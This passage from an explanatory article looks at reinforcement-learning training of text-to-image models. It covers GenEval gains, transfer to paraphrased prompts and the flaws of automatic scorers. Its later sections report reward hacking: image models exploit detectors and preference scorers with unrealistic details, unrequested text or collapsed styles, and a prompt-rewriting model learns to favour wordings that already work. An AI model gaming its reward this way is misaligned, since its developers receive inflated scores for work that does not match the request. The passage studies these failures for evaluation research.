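| Colours of two such objects | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Five or six objects, after training on two to four | 0.13 | 0.48 |

The results for objects left out of the later training are encouraging. The model couldn't have learned the right colours for those objects one by one, so it must have become better at following colour words in general. However, it had seen the objects in its original training.

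The method needs some successes to start from. If every image in a group gets the same reward, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that group. A model that draws a blue banana correctly 1% of the time would produce at least one success in only about 18% of groups of 20. The method therefore favours abilities the model already has but seldom uses, like the blue triangles that Park and colleagues' models could draw only after an exaggerated request. Rewarding wrong images for the parts they get right also helps.

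### Whether the gains survive a new wording

To keep the training prompts separate from the test prompts, Liu and colleagues removed any training prompt that differed from a test prompt only in the order of the objects. But both sets came from the same templates, so the GenEval results can't show how well the model does when someone phrases the request differently.

They also tested the model on T2I-CompBench++, whose objects and relations differ substantially from those in training. The colour score rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and the score for positions in the plane of the picture rose from 0.29 to 0.54. The texture score fell slightly, and scores for other relations barely changed. The colour gain closed about 19% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 58% for single objects on GenEval. This comparison is rough because the benchmarks use different scoring, but it suggests that only part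 of the gain carried over.

*PromptRL* (2026) reports that image models trained by reinforcement learning can exploit superficial patterns in their training prompts, and that performance collapses on prompts with the same meaning but different syntax. Training meant to improve prompt following can therefore make a model more brittle.

A larger gap between scores on template prompts and paraphrases doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse at paraphrases. Suppose it succeeds on 63% of both before training, and on 95% of template prompts and 75% of paraphrases afterwards. It has improved on both, but the gap has grown from zero to 20 points. Researchers need the scores for both kinds of prompt before and after training to distinguish this from a loss of ability.

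*PromptRL* addresses brittleness to wording by training a language model alongside the image model. The language model writes different versions of each prompt, and both models learn from the scores of the resulting images. This exposes the image model to more wordings, but it also rewards the language model for finding wordings that already work. Testing the image model alone, on paraphrases from another source, would show whether it had become less sensitive to wording or the language model had only learned to avoid wordings that the image model handles badly.

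### What an automatic scorer teaches by mistake

The object detector saves people from judging huge numbers of images, but the model learns whatever the detector rewards. *EPIC* (2026), which proposes a way to control image generators without retraining them, used GPT-5.5 to recheck 227 of its images that GenEval had marked wrong. GPT-5.5 judged 190 correct, including 29 of 41 on colour prompts. People didn't confirm these verdicts, and GPT-5.5 makes mistakes, but if even half are right, GenEval rejects many correct images from newer systems. A model trained on its scores would learn to avoid images that the detector misreads, even when they match the prompt.

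This makes small gains near the top of the scale hard to interpret. According to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a later method, TempFlow-GRPO, raised the GenEval score from Flow-GRPO's 0.95 to 0.97 with fewer training steps. The extra 0.02 could come from better images or a closer fit to the detector. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) adds a newer test, GenEval2, partly because developers may have optimised their models for the original. It keeps the 800 official prompts out of training, but new prompts alone don't test paraphrases.

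A model can also score highly while producing poor images. When Liu and colleagues removed the penalty for moving away from the original model, the GenEval score was still 0.95, but a separate measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77, compared with 4.01 when the penalty was kept. When they trained on PickScore without the penalty, image quality did not fall, but the outputs converged on one style and different seeds gave nearly identical pictures.

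Combining several scorers helps only partly. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models exploited scorers of both visual appeal and prompt following, typically by producing unrealistic details that still scored highly. Adding a scorer trained to recognise such details reduced the problem. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some scorers encouraged unrequested, garbled text, and adds checks for this and other known faults. The same vision-language model runs these checks and scores how well the images follow the prompt, so both may miss an error that the model can't recognise.

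Such checks work only for faults that developers have already noticed. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) checks for visual habits that a generator picks up from the model criticising its images, such as adding unrequested sunsets. Another vision-language model answers four yes-or-no questions about every test image, which replaces much inspection by hand.
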